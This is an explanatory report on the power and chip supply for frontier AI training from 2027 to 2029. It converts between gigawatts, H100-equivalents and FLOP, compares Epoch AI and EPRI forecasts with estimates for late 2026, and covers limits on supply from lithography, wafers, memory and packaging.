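# Power and chip supply for frontier AI from 2027 to 2029, and what comes after

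## Units, conversions and the supply of power and chips in late 2026

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers, the frontier laboratories, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Training and running these models takes very large numbers of specialised chips and roughly as much electricity as a city uses. Many of the public estimates of chip and power supply come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that compiles databases of AI chips, data centres and models. Leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

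How much power and how many chips the world can supply in 2027, 2028 and 2029 directly affects how fast AI can develop. Forecasters, chip makers and AI laboratories have all published figures, but some are in gigawatts and others are in chips, dollars or arithmetic operations. Comparing them requires converting between units, which can easily introduce an error of a factor of two.

### Why a model needs both chips and electricity

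A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications and additions. One such operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation). FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a chip performs each second, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

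Ordinary processors are too slow for this work, so developers use accelerators, chips that perform many operations in parallel. The main ones are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven running continuously, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that the building has to remove. Epoch AI points out that where the grid cannot supply enough electricity, the expensive chips sit unused in warehouses.

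### From the chip to the campus

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design accelerators, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all of them (Huawei's come from a separate supply chain). An accelerator's processor can calculate no faster than data reaches it, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory placed right beside it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor on a shared base. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the most used. TSMC and the memory makers depend on equipment suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest part of this supply chain, which in late 2025 was perhaps HBM, according to Epoch AI.

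Server makers mount the finished accelerators in servers and stack the servers in racks. Nvidia's NVL72, a common configuration for its Blackwell chips, connects 72 GPUs in one rack, and the GPUs alone draw more than 70 kilowatts. A data centre holds many such racks along with networking, cooling and transformers, and a campus is several of these buildings on one site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that by early 2025 the leading AI supercomputers each had more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

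Accelerators use only about 40% of the electricity in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other server components, the network, cooling and losses.

### What a published gigawatt figure counts

IT power is the electrical capacity available to a site's computing hardware. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a peak ratio of facility power to IT power of about 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 1 GW of IT power therefore needs a supply of about 1.2 to 1.4 GW. Both terms describe capacity, and a site may use less than that at any given time.

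Contracted power is a looser measure that covers capacity a company has signed for, often years before anyone switches it on. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom for roughly 3.5 GW of TPU capacity, reported in City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*, begins in 2027. Broadcom's finance chief spoke of more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Neither figure covers hardware that was running in 2026. Press reports and company statements often give a gigawatt figure without specifying which of these quantities they mean. Mistaking contracted power for running IT power can produce an error far larger than the 20 to 40% difference between IT and facility power.

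Epoch AI estimates IT power from visible cooling equipment, or from chip counts where it has them. It reports that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### H100-equivalents

AI chips differ too much for a simple count to be meaningful, so they are usually compared in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the figure by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's table of shipments implies about 0.67 for Amazon's Trainium2 and about 0.32 for the A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100.

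These ratios come from specifications on paper, and Epoch AI warns that they hold best for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can read the model's parameters from memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and the links between chips, which made the size of the resulting error clearer. On that index, world capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. H100-equivalents are therefore the right unit for estimating how large a model someone could train, but much less useful for estimating how many users a data centre could serve.

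### One gigawatt, worked through

OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years in units of power. It had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Converting that to a number of chips requires knowing which chips OpenAI rented, which it has not disclosed.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* works around this by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, with a lag of several months. In the documentation's made-up example, Nvidia sells a million H100s and a million A100s in one year. Each H100 needs 1,500 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and other equipment, and each A100 needs 1,000 watts. Under the assumption, 60% of the power OpenAI added that year went to H100s and 40% to A100s. An additional 100 megawatts would therefore support 40,000 of each chip. Since an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, the total is about 53,000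 H100-equivalents.

With real sales figures, the method gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's 1.9 GW, or about 0.9 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the total. The calculation treats the 1.9 GW as IT power. If OpenAI's figure included cooling, the count would drop to around 1.3 million, near the bottom of the interval. A separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill, which press reports put at $16 billion, by plausible rental prices and gets a broadly similar amount of compute.

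The step from chips to training compute needs three more numbers. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40% of peak is a reasonable allowance. A run of three and a half months lasts about 9.2 million seconds. For one gigawatt:

0.9 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 9.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

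That is about six times the training compute of Grok 4, which the same gigawatt could supply in 16 days.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Major laboratories now also train in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes an H100 about twice as fast, so the true figure could be up to double. It could also be lower, because no laboratory gives all its chips to one run for a whole season. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

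Newer chips fit more computation into the same gigawatt. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. Given the rated power of the older chips (400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100), the B200 is about 1.65 times as efficient as the H100. If servers add the same proportion of overhead, a gigawatt of B200s holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and yields 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

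Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, though Epoch AI notes that it had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July 2026. The Rubin line in the table is an extrapolation from the B200 that assumes two years of energy efficiency gains at the long-run rate of about 40% a year.

| Hardware filling 1 GW of IT power | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
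| H100 only, at 1,500 watts each | 0.67 million | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI's mix at the end of 2025 | 0.9 million | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| B200 only | 1.1 million | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin, if efficiency follows the trend | about 2.2 million | about 8 × 10²⁷ |

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which it built up with Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, gives some support for the lower end. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents on about 1.1 GW, or 0.64 million per gigawatt. This is close to the H100 line, and Trainium2 does about as much computation per watt as the H100.

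### The world's stock of chips and power

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. They had also shipped about 20 million individual AI chips, but the figures match only by coincidence, since many of those chips are weaker than an H100 and many are stronger. The total leaves out smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired hardware, which matters little while the stock grows this fast. Revisions to the estimates matter more. In March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, new disclosures from Amazon cut the estimated number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. In January, different assumptions about which TPUs Google was buying had raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%.

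Not all of the 20 million were running. Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any cloud company has them, and installation takes further time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of that year said it took weeks. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If the lag is two quarters, the total is 12 million. So between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold was not yet in use. Most of that gap comes from sales growth, because the latest quarter alone made up a fifth of the total.

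Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres had reached about 30 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a much lower figure of "over 10 GW" because it counts only the chips, which then totalled a little over 15 million H100-equivalents. If chips use 40% of a site's power, 10 GW of chips implies 25 GW of data centres, which is roughly consistent with the 30 GW estimate.

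Growth rates in Epoch AI's 2026 publications imply that roughly 40 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of September 2026. Sales had reached 16 million by September 2025, and the last quarter of that year added about 4 million. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5 times a year, which would add roughly 19 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Multiplying the 16 million by the 2.6-fold annual growth in capacity gives 42 million, but both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement confirms only the arithmetic. As a partial check, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. These are equivalent to 2 million H100s, a quarter of the sales that the growth rate implies for all makers in that quarter.

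Assuming the same lags as before, 25 to 31 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's July 2026 overview gave power only as "tens of gigawatts". If the chips sold since December were about as efficient as the B200, they would need a little over 20 GW of facility power. That would bring the total to more than 50 GW for all chips sold and perhaps 35 to 45 GW for those in service. These power figures are the least certain in this section and could easily be off by a quarter.

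### Four limits on supply

Running compute takes chips, power, buildings and money, and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that in one year factories deliver chips for 12 GW, utilities and generators can power 10 GW, builders finish data halls for 8 GW and investors will fund 15 GW. Only 8 GW of new capacity can run that year, and a third of the chips go unused. A forecast based on a single input therefore gives an upper limit on new capacity, and the lowest of the four limits determines how much is added.

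Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on AI chips has continued to bring roughly the same demand for electricity. Higher spending on chips therefore requires a roughly proportional increase in power stations and grid connections. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which would pay for about 26 GW a year at that price.

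Observers disagree about which limit is the tightest. The memory shortage of late 2025 suggested that it was chips. Power has had at least as much public attention, but Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that it was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. GPU rental prices rose about 30% during the first months of 2026, which shows that compute in operation was scarce but not which of the four inputs caused the shortage.

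## Forecasts that extend past growth

One of the largest AI models of 2020 took 600,000 times as much training compute as the 2012 model that first made deep learning popular, which amounts to growth of 5.3 times a year. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that such growth could not last because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large runs caused data congestion between processors that was hard to manage. CSET thought the slowdown might already have begun.

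Growth slowed, but only moderately. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI studied models that ranked among the ten largest at release. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) reports that the training compute of these models grew by a factor of 6.7 a year before 2018 and 4.2 a year afterwards. Extending the earlier rate from 2018 would have overestimated training compute in 2025 by a factor of 26. For language models since 2020, however, Epoch AI finds growth by a factor of about 5 a year, close to the average over CSET's eight years. All three obstacles were real, and developers kept scaling despite them. A useful forecast has to estimate how large a training run can get before an obstacle stops it.

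Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of a quantity against time, fit a straight line and extend it, then check whether a known limit would stop the growth before the end of the line. A straight line means a constant growth factor. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so a doubling time of seven months means growth of 3.3 times a year. Small differences in the fitted rate compound quickly. Over six years, growth of 5 times a year gives almost four times as much as growth of 4 times a year.

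### Epoch AI's 2024 scaling study

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year through 2030. The largest training runs at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years at that rate would lead to runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow in 2030.

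| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, a network of US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | no supply involved | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

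The power estimate compares what a run would need with what the grid could supply. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW including cooling. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would be 4 times as energy-efficient by then, that 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that the run would last 3 times as long. Together these assumptions reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Meta's, or roughly 6 GW.

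On the supply side, the study started from about 40 GW of US data centres of all kinds and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives 90 GW in 2030. Non-AI computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW North America had for AI at the end of 2023. If one company held a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single run, the run would get 8 GW, slightly more than it needed. A single 5 GW campus could also reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but only by training for more than 300 days.

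A run of that size would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with growth in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its median projection was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one run.

The estimate for training data had the widest range. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the indexed web held about 500 trillion of them, some 30 times the largest training sets then known. A model with 30 times as much data can make good use of 30 times as many parameters. Training compute rises with the product of data and parameters, so the whole web would support a run with about 900 times as much compute, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could roughly triple the data. The study left out text generated by other models. Such text might remove the limit but would, by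 the study's rough estimate, double the compute needed.

Latency is the delay as signals pass between chips and through a model's layers. Training handles batches of data one after another, and each batch must pass through every layer and back. Using fewer, larger batches helps, but very little beyond a certain batch size. A training run therefore has a minimum duration however many chips it uses. Epoch AI found that this minimum would start to matter only for runs more than ten times the size of the projected one.

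According to the study, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible by 2030. Power would become the limiting factor first, followed by chips. The study left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars the hardware would cost.

### The EPRI forecast of power for a single run

The paper by EPRI and Epoch AI, published in August 2025, converts growth in compute into growth in power with one formula:

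growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in hardware efficiency)

Recent history fits it fairly well. Each year, compute grew about 4x, run length 1.26x and efficiency 1.4x, which implies that power grew 2.27x. The measured growth was about 2.2x.

EPRI assumed that compute would keep growing about 4.2 times a year through 2030, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9, and that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year. The low efficiency figure averages two historical estimates, 26% for a broad set of chips and 40% for the leading ones, and the high figure adds a switch to 8-bit training over five years. EPRI assumed run length would grow by only 10% to 20% a year, because many runs already lasted more than 100 days and developers were under pressure to release new models quickly. Random draws from all three ranges gave power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year.

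Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. (Five years of growth at those rates from exactly 100 MW would give 5 to 20 GW, so the published range corresponds to a start nearer 80 MW.)

The formula's weakness is that it treats its three inputs as independent, even though run length is itself part of training compute. If runs stop getting longer, a developer may build a bigger cluster to compensate, as the forecast assumes, or may accept slower growth in compute. Epoch AI acknowledged this problem in its summary of the work, and the paper therefore also extends the historical growth in power directly, at 2.2 times a year. Neither version models whether anyone can supply the electricity, though EPRI said that growth of 4 times a year would almost certainly have to slow by the 2030s.

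The same paper projected that the power capacity of all AI data centres worldwide would exceed 100 GW by 2030. It assumed 10 GW in 2025, half of it in the United States, and growth of 60% to 70% a year.

### Growth rates measured in 2026

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and ChatGPT had just started the AI boom, it was growing about 6 times a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and notes that it could reflect a lull between chip generations.

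In January 2026 Epoch AI had reported that total world capacity was doubling every seven months, but the total still included the effect of the 2023 surge. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, total capacity comes to grow at the same rate, and this has largely happened. By November, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, doubling in just under nine months.

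Individual sites have grown faster. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at one data centre had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for IT power had grown only 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months, according to an Epoch AI analysis published in September. Better chips account for the difference. AI hardware has become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which matches the ratio of the two growth rates (3.3 divided by 2.3 is about 1.4).

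The site with the most IT power can also differ from the site with the most computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus had the most IT power in November 2026, at 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. But the June analysis had expected Colossus 2 to have about a third more computing power than New Carlisle by July, because its chips do more computation per watt.

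The site trend is uncertain because it is based on only ten record-holding sites. Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates for these sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true computing power. When it randomly varied the data to reflect such errors, most of the fitted growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Over two years, computing power would grow about fivefold at the low rate and 26-fold at the high rate.

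Epoch AI also expects growth in the record for the largest site to pause. It found no site likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100-equivalents) before the second half of 2027. The fitted line reaches about 4 million in October 2027, but the largest site expected by then has 2 million. Two campuses of 3.5 and 3.7 million, due between November 2027 and January 2028, would bring the record most of the way back to the line if they open on time.

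Extending the growth in chip sales through 2029 shows where the method reaches its limit. The table starts from the September 2026 estimates above: 40 million H100-equivalents sold and about 50 GW to run them. Computing capacity then grows 2.5 times a year and energy efficiency 1.4 times, so electricity use grows 1.8 times. Each new gigawatt costs $38 billion, the current figure for a typical AI data centre.

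| End of year | H100-equivalents sold to date | Facility power needed | Cost of that year's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 125 million | 100 GW | $1.7 trillion |
| 2028 | 310 million | 185 GW | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | 790 million | 330 GW | $5.5 trillion |

AI investment in 2026 was approaching $1 trillion. Keeping growth on trend in 2027 would take a large but imaginable increase. By 2029, investment would have to be more than five times the 2026 level, and the data centres would need over two-thirds of the 477 GW that the United States generated on average in 2023. Unless hardware becomes much cheaper or investors become willing to spend far more, growth has to fall below the trend before the end of 2029.

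### How the older forecasts compare with late 2026

None of the target dates has arrived, but each forecast implies a value for late 2026 that can be set against current estimates.

| Forecast | Value implied for late 2026 | Estimate for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024: largest training run | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |
| Epoch AI, 2024: US capacity for AI | 9 GW, or up to 12 GW with cooling | 17 to 22 GW |
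| EPRI, 2025: world capacity for AI | 18 to 25 GW | 35 to 45 GW |
| EPRI, 2025: power for the largest run | 0.4 to 0.7 GW | undisclosed; largest site has 1.04 GW of IT power |

The forecasts of total power were much too low. If half of the world's running AI capacity is in the United States, as EPRI assumed, the country had already passed half of the 30 GW that the 2024 study expected in 2030. That study was cautious, relying on growth projections from utilities and analysts and assuming that nobody would build faster. EPRI's growth rate may have been reasonable, but its starting point was out of date within months. Growth of 70% from 10 GW at the start of 2025 would have given 17 GW by the end of the year. Epoch AI's later estimate for that date was 30 GW, or perhaps 18 to 24 GW excluding chips that were still uninstalled. If capacity grew at EPRI's rate from its level in late 2026, it would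 pass 100 GW during 2028, about two years early.

Forecasts of training runs are harder to score. The 2024 study's trend line implied a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2025, and by then xAI had already released Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶. No larger run has become public since, so the largest known run is now less than half the size the trend line implies. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute. They had the hardware, since the chips at New Carlisle could supply more than twice the compute the trend line now implies in three and a half months. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 from the largest known run would take growth of about 4.5 times a year, which is within the range of recent growth rates.

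Forecasts for individual sites can be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a quarter more than the June 2026 estimate. The same article projected that the largest training run two years later would use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. According to the later table, no single site will have that many before November 2027.

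The forecasters underestimated how much power the industry would find, but as far as the public record shows, they predicted the growth of the largest training runs more accurately. The 2024 power estimates are therefore a poor guide to any ceiling in 2027 to 2029, although a forecast that was too low early in a boom may still prove too high by its end.

### The limit on run length

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, and that part is likely to end soon. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also estimated that a run of more than about nine months is a mistake, because chips and algorithms improve during the run. A rival that starts later with better technology and finishes on the same day would have the better model.

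A simple calculation reproduces the estimate. Suppose that a developer wants a model on a fixed date and starts training L years before it. More time means more compute, in proportion to L, but an earlier start means older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the effective compute is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year and that price-performance improves 1.35 times. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

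On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027. The 90% interval is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Slower progress would make longer runs worthwhile. A 2022 estimate, using older inputs, put the limit at 14 to 15 months. The new limit also makes one route in the 2024 study less plausible, the 5 GW campus that would have to train a single model for over 300 days.

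Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow by a factor of about 3 a year instead of 4.2, and after three years the largest run would use 2.7 times less compute than on the old trend.

Developers could make up the difference with more chips. The computing power in a single run would have to grow 4.2-fold a year while world capacity grows about 2.6-fold, so each year's largest run would take a bigger share of the world's chips. A run that used all of Colossus 2 in late 2026 would occupy around 4% of the AI chips in operation, and by late 2029 the share would be around 17%. That is physically possible, but it would leave developers fewer chips for everything else, including serving the customers who pay for them. Epoch AI argues that the whole buildout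 would have to speed up for scaling to continue, and that with spending already near $1 trillion a year, this would require dramatic economic changes.

### One run across many sites

Hardly any single location can supply 10 GW of electricity for a training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes a design that spreads such a run across data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre links the data centres in a ring.

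Every site holds its own copy of the model. For each batch of training data, each site processes its share and computes how the parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine these changes, update their copies and begin the next batch. The exchange could take long enough to leave the chips idle.

Epoch AI tested this on an extreme case, a model of 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has to complete an update every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed a twentieth of that for communication, or about a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending the data in the remaining time requires 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

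Epoch AI estimated that the network would need $290 million of fibre and $120 million of switches, together less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres. Even if communication never overlapped with computation, the 100-day run would take only five days longer. The run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training, on hardware that was already on sale in 2025.

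Developers have already split training runs across sites. Google DeepMind trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a run that one company coordinated across many sites. But these runs were much smaller than 10 GW, and in 2026 Epoch AI still described clusters spanning several campuses as uncommon.

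There are good reasons to prefer one campus. Spreading training across distant sites adds links that can fail and makes it harder to save progress, schedule work and keep the copies in step. The developer also has to get permits and find skilled workers in 23 places instead of one, and run fibre across state lines. A single campus is also less exposed to changes in training methods, because it can run any scheme that works across distant sites, while a future scheme that needs constant communication might work only on a single campus.

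Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to spread a run across several sites only when they have no other option, probably at scales above 10 GW. Its later newsletter *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement of ten blocks of about a gigawatt each. New Carlisle is already that large. If developers link such campuses, the largest single site will no longer limit the size of a training run, and the total power and chips that one company can assemble across its sites will matter more.

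## Chip forecasts built from factory capacity

Extending the sales trend assumes that factories will keep up with it. Analysts can check this by estimating how many accelerators the factories can make. Factories make many chips on each wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 cm across. Analysts count the production lines that chipmakers have installed or ordered, estimate how many wafers those lines can process, and divide by the fraction of a wafer each accelerator needs.

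The method works best two or three years ahead. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 interview, so any plant that will contribute much in 2028 has to be under construction by now. The results can be compared with the trend line in the previous section, which requires new chips for about 45 GW of facility power in 2027, 80 GW in 2028 and 145 GW in 2029, up from about 28 GW in 2026.

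### Lithography machines

Chipmakers print circuits onto wafers with lithography machines, and the finest layers of an accelerator and its memory need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it could build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. It could also build about 130 of its older immersion machines, which print the less demanding layers, in 2026, and planned the same percentage increases for them.

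By October, ASML had warned that it could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). A machine takes more than a year from order to delivery, and ASML will not complete the first phase of its new campus until 2029. *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (Khaleej Times, 2026) estimated that the company could add perhaps a dozen machines to its 2028 output. ASML also hopes to gain output from faster assembly, faster machines and upgrades to machines its customers already own.

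### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC makes Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3 on its 3-nanometre process (N3). At the start of 2026, TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) described N3 capacity as fully booked through 2027.

AI chips have gained much of their N3 capacity by displacing other products. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take 86% of N3 wafers in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Phone makers are giving up the most. A quarter of their N3 wafers would make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPUv7s. But this source of growth is nearly exhausted. Raising AI's share from 60% to 86% gives it 43% more wafers without new factories, while raising it from 86% to 100% would add only 16%.

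After that, growth depends on new plants. TSMC expects capacity for its next-generation 2-nanometre process to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). In March, Patel said this process could so far make only phone chips. It still helps AI indirectly, because Apple is moving to it, which frees N3 capacity.

Nvidia placed binding orders for N3 well before Google and Amazon did, and SemiAnalysis's figures give it more than 70% of the wafers by 2027. Patel said that when Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026. Google's volumes have still grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Chen (2026)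 reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon's chip unit had also gained N3 capacity.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but it takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as standard DRAM. The newest version, HBM4, takes closer to four times as much. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin systems needs 170,000 DRAM wafers, three times as many as the N3 wafers it needs.

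Memory makers can shift wafers from PCs and phones to AI, but they have little room for new machines. Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a newsletter that draws partly on Patel's work, put AI's share of DRAM wafer capacity at 20% in 2026 and projected that one new memory plant would not produce wafers until the second half of 2028. If total capacity stayed flat and each gigawatt needed the same number of wafers, following the trend line would raise AI's share to about 32% in 2027 and 57% in 2028. That is physically possible, but it would take memory away from most other electronics, and contract prices for DRAM had already risen 40 to 70% by the spring of 2026.

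### Advanced packaging

The shared base in TSMC's CoWoS process is an interposer, a thin layer of wiring. TSMC makes interposers on wafers too, so the industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers a month.

TSMC doesn't publish this figure, and the estimates vary:

| Source | End of 2026 | 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's report, June 2026 | | 180,000 at year-end | 220,000 |
| "Market chatter", July 2026 | | at least 200,000 | |
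| Taiwanese press | 130,000 | | 260,000 |

The broker's report (in UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*), the July figure (in Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*) and the press estimates (in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*) all show CoWoS packaging growing fast, at 30 to 41% a year over the two years from the end of 2026. Packaging can also expand sooner than wafer production, because its equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive and its buildings are simpler.

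Other companies take on the packaging work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, could reach 45,000 CoWoS-like wafers a month by the end of 2027, and its American competitor Amkor could reach 20,000. Nvidia is paying for new lines at both. ASE's subsidiary SPIL should finish adding capacity for Nvidia by mid-2029, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026). Amkor plans to more than quadruple its output of interposer wafers in South Korea by the end of 2028.

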